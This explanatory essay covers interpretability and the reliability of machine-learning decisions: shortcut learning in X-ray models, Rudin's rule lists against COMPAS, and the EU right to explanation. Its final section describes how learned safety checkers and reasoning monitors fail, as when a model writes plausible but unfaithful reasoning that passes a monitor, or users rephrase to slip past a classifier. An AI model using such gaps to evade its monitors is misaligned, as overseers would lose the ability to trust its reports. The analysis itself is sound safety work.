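A network can also pass every test by using information that has nothing to do with the illness. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case that Zech and colleagues reported that year. Their network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and identified the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict who is sick without revealing anything about their lungs.

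Suppose a hospital has scans of 1,000 patients, half of them marked "portable". Pneumonia is present in 400 of the patients with marked scans and 50 of the others. A program that uses this shortcut, reporting pneumonia whenever it finds the word, is correct for 850 patients, or 85 percent. A second hospital uses portable machines for everyone, and a fifth of its patients have pneumonia. There the program reports pneumonia for every patient and is correct for only 20 percent.

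A check based only on answers for the first hospital's scans can't distinguish this program from a network that examines the lungs and gives the same answers. Scans from the second hospital would show the difference, so a defender of track records can fairly say the tests were too narrow. But someone would first have to suspect that the type of machine matters, and hospitals differ in many other ways that could matter instead. An explanation can suggest which difference to test, even if it is incomplete. Here, it is enough to know that the program responds to the word "portable". Rudin thinks either a readable model or an explanation added afterwards would have made this problem hard to miss.

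A network's reason for a prediction can look wrong but be right for the question the network was trained to answer. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care, it might have denied that care to the patients it was keeping alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

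Those who trust track records reply that the network was not at fault, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision it had never been tested on. That is true, and it is a good argument for approving networks one task at a time. But a trial of the network on the new decision might have exposed the problem only by sending asthmatic patients to ordinary wards, so in this case reading the model was a much safer way to find it.

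### Models that people can read from the start

For high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment, Rudin recommends models simple enough for people to understand directly, rather than opaque networks that are trusted for their good record or explained afterward.

Rudin distrusts added explanations because the usual method is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the first. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even a good imitation can work differently from the original. Reporters at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. They fitted a linear model that included race to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.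 The scores might still be unfair, but the linear model couldn't establish how COMPAS computes them.

Rudin goes further and argues that such explanations must always be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. But a perfect explanation can still be useful. The seven-row table for the three-neuron network matched that network exactly and was much easier to read. Rudin could reasonably say that the network was therefore interpretable all along, but nobody could have known that before someone worked out the table.

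COMPAS also provides her best-known evidence on accuracy. It uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A program called CORELS learned a much shorter model from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant can see in seconds which rule applied to him, and he can object that the first rule counts his age and sex against him. He can also check the inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error. The similar results make COMPAS's extra complexity hard to justify, though they don't make the short model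 accurate enough to decide who goes to jail.

Rudin found the same pattern elsewhere. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models did just as well as the black boxes. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, but reading the results exposed faults in the data, and correcting them led to significant improvements.

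She argues on theoretical grounds that many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. If the set of such models is large and varied enough, it probably contains one that people can read. Finding one can be computationally hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw images and sound. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a photographed bird with learned examples, such as a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones researchers built them from. A person can see which head the network matched, but only this last stage is readable, because ordinary layers still process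 the image before the comparison.

None of her examples writes or translates text, and no short list of rules could do either. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers come closer to a readable language model, but they are still small and take a lot of compute to run. Developers can sometimes use a language model without letting it make the decision. A lender could use one to extract income and debts from an applicant's letters, have the applicant confirm the figures, and then apply a readable scoring rule. This wouldn't help with a chatbot, where the model's text is the product.

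Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

### What European law requires

European law, by contrast, gives the person affected a right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested, if anything, that her credit was good. She went to court under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

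The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025 in a customer's case, C-203/22. The company that assessed her credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

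Of the four standards, the Court in effect required a local explanation and rejected a run trace. The explanation has to be faithful, since it must describe what the company actually did, but it doesn't have to be complete. The Court didn't ask for a global explanation of the whole model or a guarantee over all inputs. A company can't satisfy the ruling by proving that its scores are nearly always right, because the customer needs the explanation to contest her own score.

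The Court of Justice also suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can do this without understanding its network, by changing the application and running the model again. Each answer is exact for the change the lender tried. But Rudin points out that several changes may reverse the same refusal. One applicant might find it easier to cut her debt by $5,000 and increase her savings by half, while another might find it easier to get a job that pays $500 more a week, and the lender doesn't know which option is easier for a given applicant. The customer also learns little from a list of changes about how the model used the data, which the Court wants the company to describe as well.

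The GDPR rule covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 therefore also requires a local explanation, though arguably a weaker one. A bank might say that a clerk refused the loan because the model's score was below the bank's limit and the applicant had missed two payments, without explaining how the network produced the score.

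It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The EU AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026 as planned. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. For areas such as employment and access to essential services, these rules start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk and that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

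### When the checker is a learned model

Companies often screen a chatbot's answers with a classifier, a second network trained on examples that people labelled as harmful or harmless. A language model can also read the reasoning that another model writes before answering and look for signs of deception. Such checkers can handle requests that nobody could write exact rules for. But they aren't sound in the way a proof checker is, so the evidence for their reliability is again a record of tests, with the same limit of 3/*n*.

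Testing a checker by itself isn't enough. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, and the classifier checking it misses one harmful answer in 100. If the misses are unrelated to what made the chatbot fail, one answer in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. But if the classifier learned from similar text and has the same blind spots, it may miss far more of this chatbot's harmful answers than it missed in its own tests. In the worst case it misses all of them, and one answer in 1,000 is harmful and gets through. A developer can find out by testing the two together, but needs about 300,000 tests in which no harmful answer gets through to support the figure of one in 100,000.

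A checker that reads a model's written reasoning is also reliable only if that text describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model reports pneumonia because it found the word "portable" on a chest X-ray, but writes that it noticed a cloudy patch in the left lung. The patient does have pneumonia and the patch is there, so the checker finds no errors in the answer or the reasoning. If developers then train the model until the checker finds no errors in other cases, they may teach it to write reasoning that passes without changing how it reaches its answers.

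Anyone who relies on such a checker has to ask why it accepts one answer and rejects another, the same question people already had about the model. Durán and Formanek met a similar problem with simulations. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from randomly placed households, and its results are worthless if the random number generator is faulty. Every method that supports a claim of reliability therefore needs support of its own, and Durán and Formanek say they can't answer where this chain ends. For a formal proof, the chain reaches a small kernel that experts can read. For a classifier, it leads back through more tests to the people who labelled the examples, who may disagree about what counts as harmful.

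A checker has an easier job than the model it checks, because it only has to accept or reject. Developers can therefore sometimes make it small enough to verify over a range of inputs, like the 128-neuron classifier in the verification competition, or simple enough to read, like Rudin's rule lists. But a simple checker can capture less of a text's meaning, so a customer who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request is more likely to get past it.
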